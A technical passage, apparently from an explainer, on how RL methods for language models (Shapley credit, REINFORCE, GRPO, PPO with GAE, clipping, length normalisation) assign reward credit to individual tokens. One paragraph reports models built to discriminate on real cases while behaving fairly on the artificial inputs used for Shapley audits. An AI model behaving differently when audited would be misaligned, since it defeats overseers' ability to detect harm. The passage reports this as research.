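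Practical methods handle missing text more crudely. Cao and colleagues consider resampling from the policy ideal, but they fill the gaps with blank spaces and score the result with the reward model. Nath, Bagheri Garakani and colleagues (2026), in *Owen-Shapley Policy Optimization*, delete the missing segments and join the rest. They work on product search, where a phrase such as "blue midi dress" is a sensible query by itself.

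Deleting tokens can change the meaning of what remains. *TabSHAP* (2026) gives the example of removing the "5" from "Age: 50", which leaves "Age: 0", and avoids the problem by removing whole fields. Likewise, deleting only "not" from the Canberra response would make it name two capitals. Replacing tokens with placeholders avoids deletion, but the placeholders may carry information of their own. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) compares six ways to hide parts of the input from a model that reads text and images. It favors blocking the model's attention to the hidden tokens, citing this problem with substitutes such as a black patch.

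A token's effect on the scorer also differs from its effect on the writer. Suppose a program checks only the final answer to a mathematics problem. Deleting the derivation doesn't change the answer, so the derivation is a null player and gets no credit. Now suppose the policy rewrites whatever is missing, and that it answers correctly 30% of the time from scratch and 90% of the time after this derivation. If a correct answer scores 1, the derivation gets 0.3 and the answer gets 0.4.

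Reward models add a further problem because they are usually trained only on complete responses. *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a reward model can fit comparisons of complete responses perfectly and still give any score to an unfinished one. A real network's scores will be less arbitrary than the theorem allows, but the training objective doesn't ensure that its scores for fragments are meaningful.

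Rashid and colleagues therefore train on prefixes, labelling the start of a preferred response as better than the start of its rival. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the scores of two prefixes then give the probability that a response beginning with one beats a response beginning with the other. They used these scores to steer a frozen language model as it wrote, which worked better than earlier steering methods, including one that applied a complete-response reward model to prefixes. This is encouraging for assigning credit in writing order, which needs only prefixes. The full Shapley calculation also needs scores for fragments with a missing beginning or middle, such as four of the eight Canberra fragments, and prefix training doesn't cover these.

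Errors on unnatural inputs can also be deliberate. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others (2020) built models that discriminated illegally on realistic cases but behaved differently on the artificial cases used to compute Shapley values. The resulting credits made the models look fair.

Another possible payoff is the score of the best completion. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) proposes this score for partial text. If 6 is the best possible score, every prefix of the Canberra response has a payoff of 6, so every unit gets zero credit when units are added in the order they were written. These credits are the regret-based rewards from the previous section.

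### Cost and grouping

The number of coalitions doubles with each new player. Three players have 8 coalitions, 20 have about a million, and the tokens of a 500-token response have about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. Analysts therefore estimate the values. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes standard methods for doing this. One is to sample random orders of the tokens and average each token's contribution across them. Another is to score randomly chosen fragments and find the credits whose sums best predict those scores, while requiring all the credits to add up to the correct total.

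In the Canberra example, S adds 2 points in half the orders and 0 in the other half, so an average over 100 random orders would typically be off by about 0.1. But for a single 500-token response in one training step, 100 orders would take about 50,000 calls to the reward model.

Payoffs can also be random. If the policy rewrites missing words, the same fragment can get two different scores, and *llmSHAP* warns that some of the axioms can then fail. Computing one average score for each fragment and reusing it makes the credits add up again, but an irrelevant token can still get some credit because the averages are noisy.

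Using tokens as players also makes the credits depend on how the software splits words. Suppose it splits the Canberra answer into two tokens that are worthless separately. The two tokens get 2 points each, or 4 in total, compared with 3.5 for the answer as one unit. G falls from 1.5 to about 1.33 and S from 1 to about 0.67, although the text and the reward model are unchanged. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues found that counting an exact copy of a variable as another player changes the credit of the other variables.

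The *Owen value* can prevent this. According to *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value* (2025), Owen published it in 1977 as an extension of the Shapley value for players who belong to groups. The groups join in random order, and all the members of one group join before the next group starts. Putting the two answer tokens in one group restores the credits of 1.5, 3.5 and 1. Groups can also contain smaller groups, as sentences contain phrases and phrases contain words.

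Grouping tokens into phrases also reduces computation, because while the calculation divides credit within one phrase, it treats every other phrase as wholly present or wholly absent. Cao and colleagues form the groups from a grammatical parse of the response. They report that the number of reward-model calls then grows with the square of the number of units instead of exponentially.

However, the choice of groups can affect the credits. Suppose the reward model added a bonus of 3 points only when G, A and S all appeared. The Shapley value would give each unit 1 point of the bonus. With A and S in one group, the Owen value would give 1.5 points to G and 0.75 each to A and S. A parser that chose the groups would thus influence how much praise the model learns to write.

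Nath and colleagues restrict the calculation further, to unbroken runs of segments. They do this partly to avoid scoring disjointed text, and it also makes the computation grow linearly with the number of segments for a fixed maximum run length. But a middle segment can then never be the last to join, because the segments on either side of it don't form an unbroken run. If the Canberra response scored 6 and every fragment scored 0, the middle segment, "It is Canberra," would get nothing, whereas the Shapley value would give each segment 2.

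### Is a fair share a good training signal?

Kumar and colleagues argue that the axioms don't make Shapley values a good measure of importance. They focus on additivity, the part of linearity that concerns sums of games. The formula is unique only if one accepts this axiom, which a standard game theory textbook calls "mathematically convenient". In their example, a model multiplies several independent inputs that each average zero. Every coalition except the full set has a payoff of 0, so all the inputs get equal credit, even if one is much larger than the others.

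A proof that fails if any step is wrong has a similar structure. Suppose it has three steps, a correct proof earns 6 points, and any incomplete proof earns 0. If the payoff is computed by deleting steps, the Shapley value gives each step 2 points. But if the policy always gets the outer steps right and gets the middle one right only 10% of the time, the steps' advantages in a correct proof are 0, 5.4 and 0. The equal shares reasonably show which steps the proof needed, but they are much less useful for deciding which step the policy should practise.

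A positive Shapley value also doesn't mean that more of the same input would raise the score. Kumar and colleagues take a model that scores an input x as 2 − (x − 1)², where x has mean 0 and variance 1. At x = 1, the input gets a credit of 2, but moving x in either direction lowers the score. Similarly, we can't infer the effect of a second compliment from a credit of 1.5 for "Great question!"

Other critics object to the coalitions themselves. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents cases in which an exact calculation gives no credit to a feature that matters for a prediction and some credit to one that doesn't. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) traces such results to sets of features that the calculation should not have considered.

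This could happen in text with a hedge such as "I may be wrong, but". Suppose the hedge raises the score by 2 when there is no answer, because a modest non-answer scores higher than a blank reply, and lowers it by 2 when a correct answer follows. In a response with two units, the hedge and the answer, the hedge's Shapley value is zero. But the policy did write the answer, so removing the hedge would have raised the score by 2. The Shapley value is zero because it averages this loss with a gain in a reply the policy never wrote.

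These objections are strongest when credits become training rewards, because the relevant comparison is then with what the policy might otherwise have written. The effect of a hedge without an answer may still be useful to someone studying how a reward model responds to different parts of a text.

### Separating skill from luck

Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, build that comparison into the payoff and also try to remove the effect of chance. In one of their tasks, an agent's first action selects one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action determines whether the agent wins. On the luck branch, a coin flip near the start determines the result, regardless of what the agent does later.

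The players are the actions in one completed run. To find a coalition's payoff, the method reruns the task with the coalition's actions resampled from a baseline policy, then subtracts the new reward from the original. The rerun reuses the original chance events wherever it passes through the same states and takes the same actions. Where it departs from the original run, it samples new actions and chance events. The Shapley formula then divides the difference between the original reward and the reward of a rerun in which every action is resampled.

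On the luck branch, redrawing the last action doesn't change the coin flip, so that action gets zero credit, and its advantage is also zero. The two methods differ on the first action. Under a random policy, both branches win half the time, so the advantage gives the two choices the same credit. Li and colleagues report that their method gives more credit to choosing the skill branch when the run ends in a win there.

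The credits depend on the baseline. Li and colleagues show this with a small grid world in which an agent takes 13 steps to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. When the baseline was random behaviour, nearly every step received similar credit, because each one was necessary. When the baseline was a policy that could already navigate but ignored walls, fetching the key and opening the door still received credit, but the steps after the door received almost none.

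In training, the method helped most when rewards were noisy. On a 100-step version of the two-branch task, several existing methods matched or beat it without added noise, but it beat all of them when the rewards had random noise. Another task required up to 25 correct actions in a row and offered a tempting shortcut at each step. The method, combined with a procedure for replaying important parts of earlier runs, was the only one that kept working beyond 10 steps. It needed fewer runs there than the other methods, but the reruns meant it didn't reduce the total amount of simulation.

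None of these tasks involved language, and Li and colleagues expect little gain in learning speed where each action has only one possible result. Adding a token to a text is such an action, so a chat reply scored by a fixed reward model offers less luck to remove than an agent's work with unreliable tools. Reruns would also behave differently in text. A rerun in a grid world can return to a square that the original run visited and follow the original path from there, but once a token in a text differs from the original, the prefix never matches again and the policy writes everything after that point afresh. A coalition's payoff then depends mainly on where the rewriting starts, so it is close to a comparison between the original score and the expected score from an earlier prefix.

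## What do tokens learn when all of them get the same credit?

The simplest training methods score only complete responses and need no reruns. They turn each score into one number and multiply the update for every token in the response by it. If the responses are sampled from the current policy, the average update equals the one the true token advantages would give. But the update from a single batch can be far from that average, and the same number changes some tokens' probabilities much more than others.

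### One number per response

REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, is the plainest of these methods. For a response y with score R, it moves the policy's parameters in proportion to

(R − b) × ∇ log π(y | x) = (R − b) × [∇ log π(y₁ | x) + … + ∇ log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here ∇ log π is the direction that makes a response or a token more probable, and b is a *baseline*, a typical score to compare R with. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues that this suits RLHF because the reward model only scores complete responses, so one may as well treat the whole response as a single action. The paper also includes the KL penalty in R, so every token's update depends on the total penalty instead of the token's own term.

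REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) samples several responses to the same prompt and uses the average reward of the others as each response's baseline. GRPO includes the response itself in that average and also divides by the standard deviation. If four responses have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, RLOO gives them advantages of about +0.67, +0.67, −0.67 and −0.67, and GRPO gives them +1, +1, −1 and −1.

Lambert notes that leaving a response's own score out of its baseline keeps the update exactly unbiased. Including that score does little harm. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that including it only multiplies every advantage in a group of G responses by (G − 1)/G, which a higher learning rate can offset.

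Either way, these methods distinguish between responses but not between tokens in the same response when assigning credit, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves for GRPO.

If all the sampled responses to a prompt earn the same reward, their advantages are all zero and their tokens provide no learning signal. *DAPO* (2025) describes a variant of GRPO for long mathematical reasoning that discards such prompts and samples new ones until the batch is full. This step raised the trained model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any of DAPO's changes. *DAPO* added its changes one at a time, so the 8-point gain might have been different in another order.

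### Why this is right on average

Take one position in a response, where the text so far is s and the policy picks token a with probability π(a | s). Many endings can follow a. Averaging over them turns R into Q(s, a), the expected score after choosing a, so the average update from this position is

Σₐ π(a | s) × [Q(s, a) − b] × ∇ log π(a | s)

The product π × ∇ log π equals ∇π, the direction that raises the probability. Because the probabilities of all possible tokens add to 1, the ∇π terms add to zero. We can therefore replace b with any number that is the same for every token at this position, and the average won't change. If we choose V(s), the expected score before the token, the bracket becomes Q(s, a) − V(s), the token's advantage.

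In the Canberra example, the average score for the prompt was 3.6. After "Great question! It is Canberra," the policy either adds "not Sydney." or stops:

| Choice | Probability | Score | Score minus 3.6 | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add "not Sydney." | 0.25 | 6 | +2.4 | +1.5 |
| Stop | 0.75 | 4 | +0.4 | −0.5 |

REINFORCE overstates both advantages by 0.9 because the response was already doing better than average by this point. Even stopping gets a positive estimate. The policy still learns to stop less often, because the correction gets a larger estimate and the two probabilities must add up to 1.

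This argument requires responses sampled from the current policy and a baseline that doesn't depend on the token in question. GRPO's division by the standard deviation mostly preserves the balance within a response, but it changes how much each prompt counts. The division doubles the advantages when 5 of 10 answers are right (a standard deviation of 0.5) and more than triples them when only 1 of 10 is right (0.3). Liu and colleagues call this a difficulty bias because very easy and very hard questions get extra weight.

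### How far one batch can be from the average

Suppose that two of the four responses with advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1 open with "Great question!" and that the greeting has no effect on the reward. Its total depends on which two responses it landed in:

| Responses with the greeting | Total for the greeting | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both good ones | +2 | 1/6 |
| One good and one bad | 0 | 2/3 |
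| Both bad ones | −2 | 1/6 |

The average credit is zero, as it should be for a useless greeting. But in one group out of six, the greeting gets as much credit as a phrase that had made both responses good. Over 100 such groups, the average would typically be within about 0.12 of zero.

Real training doesn't repeat the same situation 100 times, and the policy changes during training. If the greeting happens to get positive credit several times in a row, it becomes more common, and further updates from the reward don't pull it back, because their average is still zero. Once all four responses open with the greeting, its credits add up to zero every time. A KL penalty would pull the policy back towards the reference model's habits, but Lambert reports that many developers of reasoning models have dropped the penalty.

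Longer responses make the noise worse. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) splits each token's update under GRPO into the token's own contribution and the contributions of all the other tokens, called *aliased credit*. If the contributions were independent and similar in size, the advantage of a 500-token response would vary about 22 (√500) times as much as one token's contribution. For a 23,000-token response, it would vary about 150 times as much.

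Some of this noise affects reasoning steps. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) points out that training reinforces any mistaken steps when the final answer is right, and discourages the sound steps before an error when the final answer is wrong.

Ahmadian and colleagues nonetheless found that REINFORCE worked better than PPO with reward models trained on human preferences. They attribute this to pre-training. A model with random parameters has to choose from its whole vocabulary at each step, but a pre-trained model puts most of its probability on a few tokens, so its updates vary less. The responses in their experiments were also much shorter than the reasoning traces that GRPO's critics focus on.

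### The same credit moves tokens by different amounts

A language model computes a raw score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the logits into probabilities. Raising one token's logit raises its probability and lowers the probabilities of all the others. If the policy samples a token that had probability p, and the response has advantage A, the update pushes that token's logit by A(1 − p) and every other token's logit by −A times that other token's own probability.

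When two tokens get the same advantage of +1 as credit, one that had a probability of 0.99 gets a push of 0.01, while one that had a probability of 0.10 gets a push of 0.90, which is 90 times as large.

The difference isn't a mistake in itself, since the policy samples rare tokens less often. In the table above, the policy adds "not Sydney." a quarter of the time, and each time it does, that choice's logit rises by 2.4 × 0.75 = 1.8. When it stops instead, the same logit falls by 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1. The average change is 0.25 × 1.8 − 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.375, which equals the choice's probability times its true advantage.

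All tokens share the model's parameters, so a large update for one token also changes the probabilities of others. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) proved that the size of a token's gradient has upper and lower bounds proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. They then measured how updates for some tokens affected others while training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

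When Yang and colleagues updated only the tokens with probabilities below 0.25, the changes across all tokens closely resembled those from a full update. Tokens above 0.75 changed more under this update, which excluded them, than under one that used only them. In a full update, slightly under half of the likely tokens in good responses became more probable, although their own gradients all pushed them up. That share counts how many tokens rose, not by how much, and a token at 0.99 has little room to rise. Yang and colleagues measured these changes after single steps of plain gradient descent, so the results may not carry over exactly to a normal training run.

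One remedy multiplies each token's advantage by αp + (1 − α), where p is the token's probability. With α at 0.3, a token with a probability of 0.10 keeps 73% of its advantage, and one at 0.99 keeps nearly all of it. The other remedy updates the unlikely tokens before the likely ones, so that the later update can repair damage from the earlier one. On the puzzles, the remedies improved the performance of a 3-billion-parameter model over plain GRPO by 35.9% and 38.5% separately, and by 46.2% together. On mathematics, they added only about a point to average accuracy. Values of α outside a narrow range could do worse than plain GRPO on the puzzles, and training collapsed when the likely tokens were updated first.

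Training should not ignore rare tokens. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that they account for most of the gradient in a DAPO step, and that leaving them out hurt the results. Yang and colleagues found that masking the likely tokens also hurt the results. As *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (2026) summarizes the dispute, rare tokens keep the policy exploring different lines of reasoning, but their large gradients can destabilize it.

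### How much credit can a position hold?

At some positions, the policy is so sure of the next token that the choice can hardly account for the result. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, turn this into a bound. They ask how the probabilities of the next token would change if one already knew how the response would turn out. For one token, the measure is the ratio

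(probability of the token given the text so far and the final reward) / (probability given only the text so far)

A ratio above 1 means the token is more common in responses with that reward than in general. The logarithm of this ratio, averaged over tokens and rewards, is the *mutual information* between the next token and the reward, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Mutual information can't exceed the position's *entropy* (−Σ p log p over all possible tokens), which measures the policy's uncertainty about the next token.

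Suppose a checker gives 1 point for Canberra and 0 for Sydney, and the policy outputs Canberra 80% of the time. Among correct replies, the probability of "Canberra" is 1, so its ratio is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The entropy at that position is about 0.50, and the mutual information is also 0.50 because the city determines the reward. If the policy output Canberra 99% of the time, both would fall to about 0.06.

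If the policy writes "Great question!" half the time, the entropy at the opening is 0.69, higher than at the city. But the greeting doesn't affect the reward, so its mutual information with the reward is zero. Entropy is an upper limit on a position's credit, not an estimate of it, as He and colleagues stress. In this example, giving more credit to uncertain tokens would favour the praise over the answer.

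The ceiling also applies only to the average over a position's possible tokens. If the policy writes "Sydney" 1% of the time, that token should get a lot of blame whenever it appears, even though the position as a whole holds little information.

Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange*, measured something close to true credit on mathematics problems. They replaced a token with the policy's most likely alternative, generated 32 continuations from each version, and compared how often the answers were right. Replacing early tokens changed the accuracy considerably, while replacing late ones changed it little. The amounts of credit were therefore quite different at the start and end of responses, even though entropy was high in both places and allowed similar amounts.

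He and colleagues tested whether uncertain positions are at least good places to train. They split tokens by whether the response was right and whether the position's entropy was above average, then trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on one group at a time. In right answers, training on confident tokens took 5.5 times as many steps as training on uncertain ones to reach the same average accuracy. Training on the confident tokens also narrowed the range of solutions, and given 256 attempts per problem, the model solved fewer problems than before training. In wrong answers, training on uncertain tokens reached its plateau about 1.5 times as fast as training on confident ones.

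These results fit the bound, but the large push on rare tokens would produce much the same pattern, because the policy samples rare tokens more often at uncertain positions. He and colleagues use the results to justify a version of GRPO that increases the advantage at uncertain positions. DATC also reweights GRPO's tokens.

### Clipping

Generating responses is slow, so developers often make several updates from the same batch. After the first one, the responses no longer come from the current policy. GRPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it, and it borrows PPO's *clipping* to limit how far the ratio can go. For each token, it maximizes

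min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

where clip replaces any ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. If a token in a good response has already risen past 1 + ε times its old probability, it contributes nothing more to updates from that batch. The same holds for a token in a bad response that has fallen below 1 − ε times its old probability.

*DAPO* shows how clipping affects rare tokens. With ε at the usual 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before it stops contributing to the update. A token at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its rise. In DAPO's early runs, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. DAPO therefore raises the upper limit on the ratio of new to old probability to 1.28. It leaves the lower limit at 0.8, because loosening it would let the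 probabilities of rare tokens fall to zero.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the tokens that clipping blocked most often in good responses during one GRPO run. The list includes "Wait", "Next", "Since" and "Instead", which can start a new line of reasoning, but also "the", "1" and "+". *DLER* (2025) also found that many clipped tokens were unlikely transition words at positions where the model was uncertain.

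Clipping helps explain why researchers have given opposite advice about unlikely tokens. Yang and colleagues got better results by reducing the influence of these tokens, while another group got better results by updating only the highest-entropy positions, where unlikely tokens are common. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) notes that Yang and colleagues made 2 updates from each batch and the other group made 16.

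The ratios of rare tokens spread out faster than those of likely tokens. In theory, the variance of a token's ratio is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the token's probability, and a fit to real training data gave an exponent of 1.90 instead of 2. After a few updates, most rare tokens are still inside the clipping limits and dominate the gradient. As updates continue, clipping removes a large share of them, and likely tokens dominate instead. Experiments with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model showed this reversal as the policy moved further from the one that generated the responses.

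If a token in a bad response has become more probable since the policy wrote it, the objective does not cap its ratio. If the token's probability has tripled, its negative advantage is multiplied by three. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* argues that the missing cap matters more for GRPO than for PPO, because GRPO gives a negative advantage to every useful token in a bad response.

In RLHF with a learned reward model, clipping may hardly matter. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average, and that removing it made no meaningful difference to learning. Their trained policies stayed close to the policies that generated the responses.

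### Long wrong answers

The original GRPO objective also averages over the tokens of each response before averaging over responses, so each token's advantage is divided by the response's length. If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.01 when the answer is 100 tokens long and −0.001 when it is 1,000 tokens long.

An early token that leads to a wrong answer gets ten times the penalty when the answer is a tenth as long, so the policy learns to make its wrong answers longer. Among right answers, short ones get the larger push per token, so the policy learns to favor them. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) describes the same mechanism and reports that a related method produced longer outputs when it trained on both right and wrong answers than when it trained on right ones alone. This effect is separate from any preference for length in the reward model, since it occurs even when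 the reward depends only on the final answer.

Liu and colleagues fix the problem by dividing by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of the actual length. They also drop the division by the standard deviation and call the result Dr. GRPO. *DAPO* divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so that a token in a long response counts as much as one in a short response. *λ-GRPO* (2025) argues that such rules remain heuristic and proposes learning the weights. Liu and colleagues also found the problem in PPO implementations. All five of the popular open-source ones they checked divided by response length, although PPO's published objective doesn't.

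They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics. Responses grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward levelled off. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers on the test problems were substantially shorter, and accuracy didn't drop. *DAPO* reports a small gain in accuracy, from 41 to 42 on AIME 2024, and steadier training. The original rule had penalized very long responses full of gibberish and repetition too lightly.

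DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained with GRPO, is weaker evidence than it might seem. Liu and colleagues report that its wrong answers averaged about 8,200 characters and its right ones about 5,000, a ratio of 1.65. But the ratio was already 1.67 in the model it started from. Harder questions need longer attempts and produce more errors, which could account for both ratios.

### Which tokens change in the end?

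In mathematics training, giving all tokens equal credit changes surprisingly few of the policy's choices. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared each trained model's next-token probabilities with its base model's at every position in responses written by the trained models. The team measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and log 2, about 0.69, for distributions with no overlap.

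The divergence was near zero at over 83% of positions for a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO, and at over 98% for a version trained with SimpleRL, a more tightly constrained recipe based on GRPO. Training the same base model to imitate example answers changed many more positions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) and *The Imitation Game* (2026) found the same contrast between reinforcement learning and imitation.

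Even where the distributions clearly differed, the trained model's most likely token was already among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases with DAPO and over 90% with SimpleRL. The changes were largest near the start of responses and rose slightly again at the end. They weren't tied to particular words. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at changed positions, yet the two models' predictions agreed at most of its occurrences.

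The team then swapped tokens to see whether the changed positions mattered. In one direction, the base model wrote the response, but the trained model chose the token wherever the two diverged strongly. In the other direction, the trained model wrote and the base model chose at those positions. The results on AIME 2024 were:

| Writer | Tokens swapped in from | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens changed per response |
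|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | SimpleRL | 8.2% | over 25% | 38 (3.9%) |
| SimpleRL | Base model | 25.5% | under 8.3% | 29 (5%) |
| Base model | DAPO | 8.2% | over 44% | 280 (7.8%) |
| DAPO | Base model | 44.8% | under 8.5% | 173 (10.1%) |

A few dozen token choices per response thus accounted for all of SimpleRL's improvement. Accuracy rose and fell gradually with the number of swaps, so no single token was decisive. Most of the base model's substitutes looked sensible, and a human reader might have considered some interchangeable with the originals. Their effect came from the text each model wrote after them.

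The swaps show that the changed positions matter together, but they don't prove that training gave credit to the right tokens. Some of the changes could be accidents of sampling or side effects of pushes on other tokens. The sparsity also has causes unrelated to whether the credit was right. Where the policy is already nearly certain, the push is tiny, and even a sizable change in a logit barely alters the probabilities. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* traces the sparsity to the gradient being concentrated on rare tokens.

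Individual updates are small as well. Deng and colleagues found that in the later stage of a GRPO run, when accuracy had nearly levelled off, over 99% of token probabilities changed by less than 0.06 in an update. The larger changes fell mostly on uncertain tokens. Numerals and mathematical symbols were slightly more likely to be among them than words such as "but" and "wait".

All of these measurements come from training on problems with checkable answers, not on human judgments. Training with a reward model that gives higher scores for a friendly tone could change quite different tokens.

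In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared Llama-2-chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback, with its base model on 1,000 prompts. The chat model's token was also the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions, and among its top three at 92.2%. Most of the remaining tokens concerned style or safety, such as "Thank", "However", "sorry" and the "Great" of "Great question". In one answer to a question about dogs, the key word "Chihuahua" was the base model's first choice once the chat model had written a polite opening.

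Llama-2-chat had learned from example answers before it learned from preferences, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two stages. Lin and colleagues also examined Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which had learned only from examples. That training changed a similar share of tokens, and many of the same words, so preference training may have had little to do with the polite openings.

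## Can PPO's value function find the tokens that matter?

PPO's value function could find the tokens that matter if its predictions were accurate, but in tests on mathematics, standard value functions could barely distinguish a good next step from a bad one. In 2026, researchers got much better predictions by also giving the value function other attempts at the same problem. There is less evidence from human preferences, and in one test that used them, PPO did best when it relied least on the value function's predictions.

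### From one score to a change at each token

PPO trains its value function, also called the *critic*, alongside the policy. After every token, the critic outputs V(s), a prediction of the final score. Training reduces the squared difference between each prediction and the reward that followed.

A token that makes a high score more likely should raise the prediction. The *temporal-difference error*, or TD error, measures the change:

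δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward on the token, s is the text before the token, and s′ is that text with the token added. Apart from the KL penalty, r is zero until the last token, where it is the response's score. At the last token, V(s′) is zero because no more reward will come.

Suppose the value function predicts 3.0 for the prompt about Australia's capital, 4.0 after "Great question!" and 4.5 after "It is Canberra,". The finished response scores 6.

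| Unit | Prediction before | Prediction or score after | TD error | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Great question!" (G) | 3.0 | 4.0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| "It is Canberra," (A) | 4.0 | 4.5 | +0.5 | +0.9 |
| "not Sydney." (S) | 4.5 | 6.0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

The true advantages come from the policy's real expected scores, which were 3.6, 3.6 and 4.5 before the three units. This value function overestimates the value of praise, so G's advantage is one point too high and A's is too low.

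As marginal contributions in the order of writing, the TD errors add up to 3, which is the score minus the first prediction.

### How much PPO relies on the predictions

PPO doesn't have to use the TD errors alone. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a formula that also counts later TD errors, with weights that shrink with distance:

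Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

This is *generalized advantage estimation* (GAE), where λ is a setting between 0 and 1. When λ = 0, only the token's own TD error remains, which is the change in predicted value across that token. When λ = 1, the later predictions cancel, leaving the final score minus the prediction before the token.

| Unit | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | +1.0 | +1.63 | +3.0 |
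| A | +0.5 | +1.25 | +2.0 |
| S | +1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

With λ = 1, the useless greeting (G) gets the most credit, but this is mostly noise. If the policy had then named Sydney and scored 0, G would have received −3.0. Over many responses, G averages 3.6 − 3.0 = +0.6. Other openings average the same, so the policy doesn't learn to prefer praise.

With λ = 0, G gets +1.0 whatever follows it. If the value function correctly predicts 3.6 after other openings, those openings get only +0.6, and the policy learns to praise more. Further samples repeat the mistake until the value function's training corrects it. Schulman and colleagues consider such bias more harmful than noise, because it can lead training to a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

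They also relate GAE to potential-based shaping. The TD errors are rewards shaped with the value function as the potential, and λ discounts them further. This extra discount keeps errors in the predictions from fully cancelling on average, as they would without it. A low λ therefore helps when the predictions are good. With exact values, λ = 0 would give each unit its true advantage, without noise from later tokens.

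In a long response, the advantage estimates rely heavily on the value function's predictions even when λ is close to 1. At λ = 0.99, a token 500 places before the end receives less than 1% of the last TD error, the only one that contains the actual score.

### The KL penalty reaches every token

The score arrives at the end, but the KL penalty gives PPO a reward at every token. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) writes out the usual arrangement, in which each token has the reward

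rₜ = −β [log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

and the last token has the response's score as well. PPO thus has a dense signal even when the human judgment is sparse.

With β at 0.1, as in the first section, G's penalty of about 0.07 lowers its TD error from 1.0 to 0.93. The same term can also raise a token's TD error. If the policy gave a token a probability of 0.1 and the reference model gave it 0.4, choosing it would add 0.14. However, the term's average over the policy's possible choices is never positive.

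This signal depends only on the two probabilities, so a vital token and a useless one can receive the same penalty. It still helps keep useless tokens from becoming more likely. If chance updates raised G's probability to 0.9, its penalty would grow to 0.13 with no gain in score to offset it. When a token does raise the score, that gain can outweigh the penalty.

GAE also affects which penalties count towards a token's advantage. With λ = 1, the advantage includes the penalties on that token and later ones, but not those on earlier tokens, which the token could not have influenced. Some newer implementations subtract the penalty directly from the training objective, so it never enters the advantages.

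### When PPO resembles equal credit

PPO's advantages hardly distinguish between tokens when the value function's predictions are small compared with the final score, a case that Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider in *S2T-RLHF*. Subtracting such small predictions leaves nearly every token with an advantage of the same sign as the score and almost the same size. If the value function had predicted 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 before the three units of the Canberra response, their advantages at λ = 1 would be 5.7, 5.6 and 5.5. PPO would then behave much like the methods that give all tokens equal credit.

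This theoretical remark about RLHF rests on an assumption that Chen and colleagues call reasonable when the value function is imperfect. The assumption is most plausible early in training, because even a weak value function soon learns the average score.

However, tokens can share a sign without it. At λ = 1, the sign of the credit changes within a response only where the predictions cross the final score. The earlier predictions of 3.0, 4.0 and 4.5 are all below the final score of 6, so all three units get positive credit. If the response had stopped after "It is Canberra" and scored 4, G would get +1.0, A would get 0, and the decision to stop would get −0.5.

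Starting the value function as a copy of the reward model may make its early predictions worse. Lambert reports that developers commonly do this, a practice that goes back to InstructGPT. But the reward model was trained to score only complete responses. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a study of summarization with human preferences, found that the reward models' outputs before the final token were almost always negative. A copy would therefore begin by predicting negative scores for nearly all unfinished text, including text that was going well.

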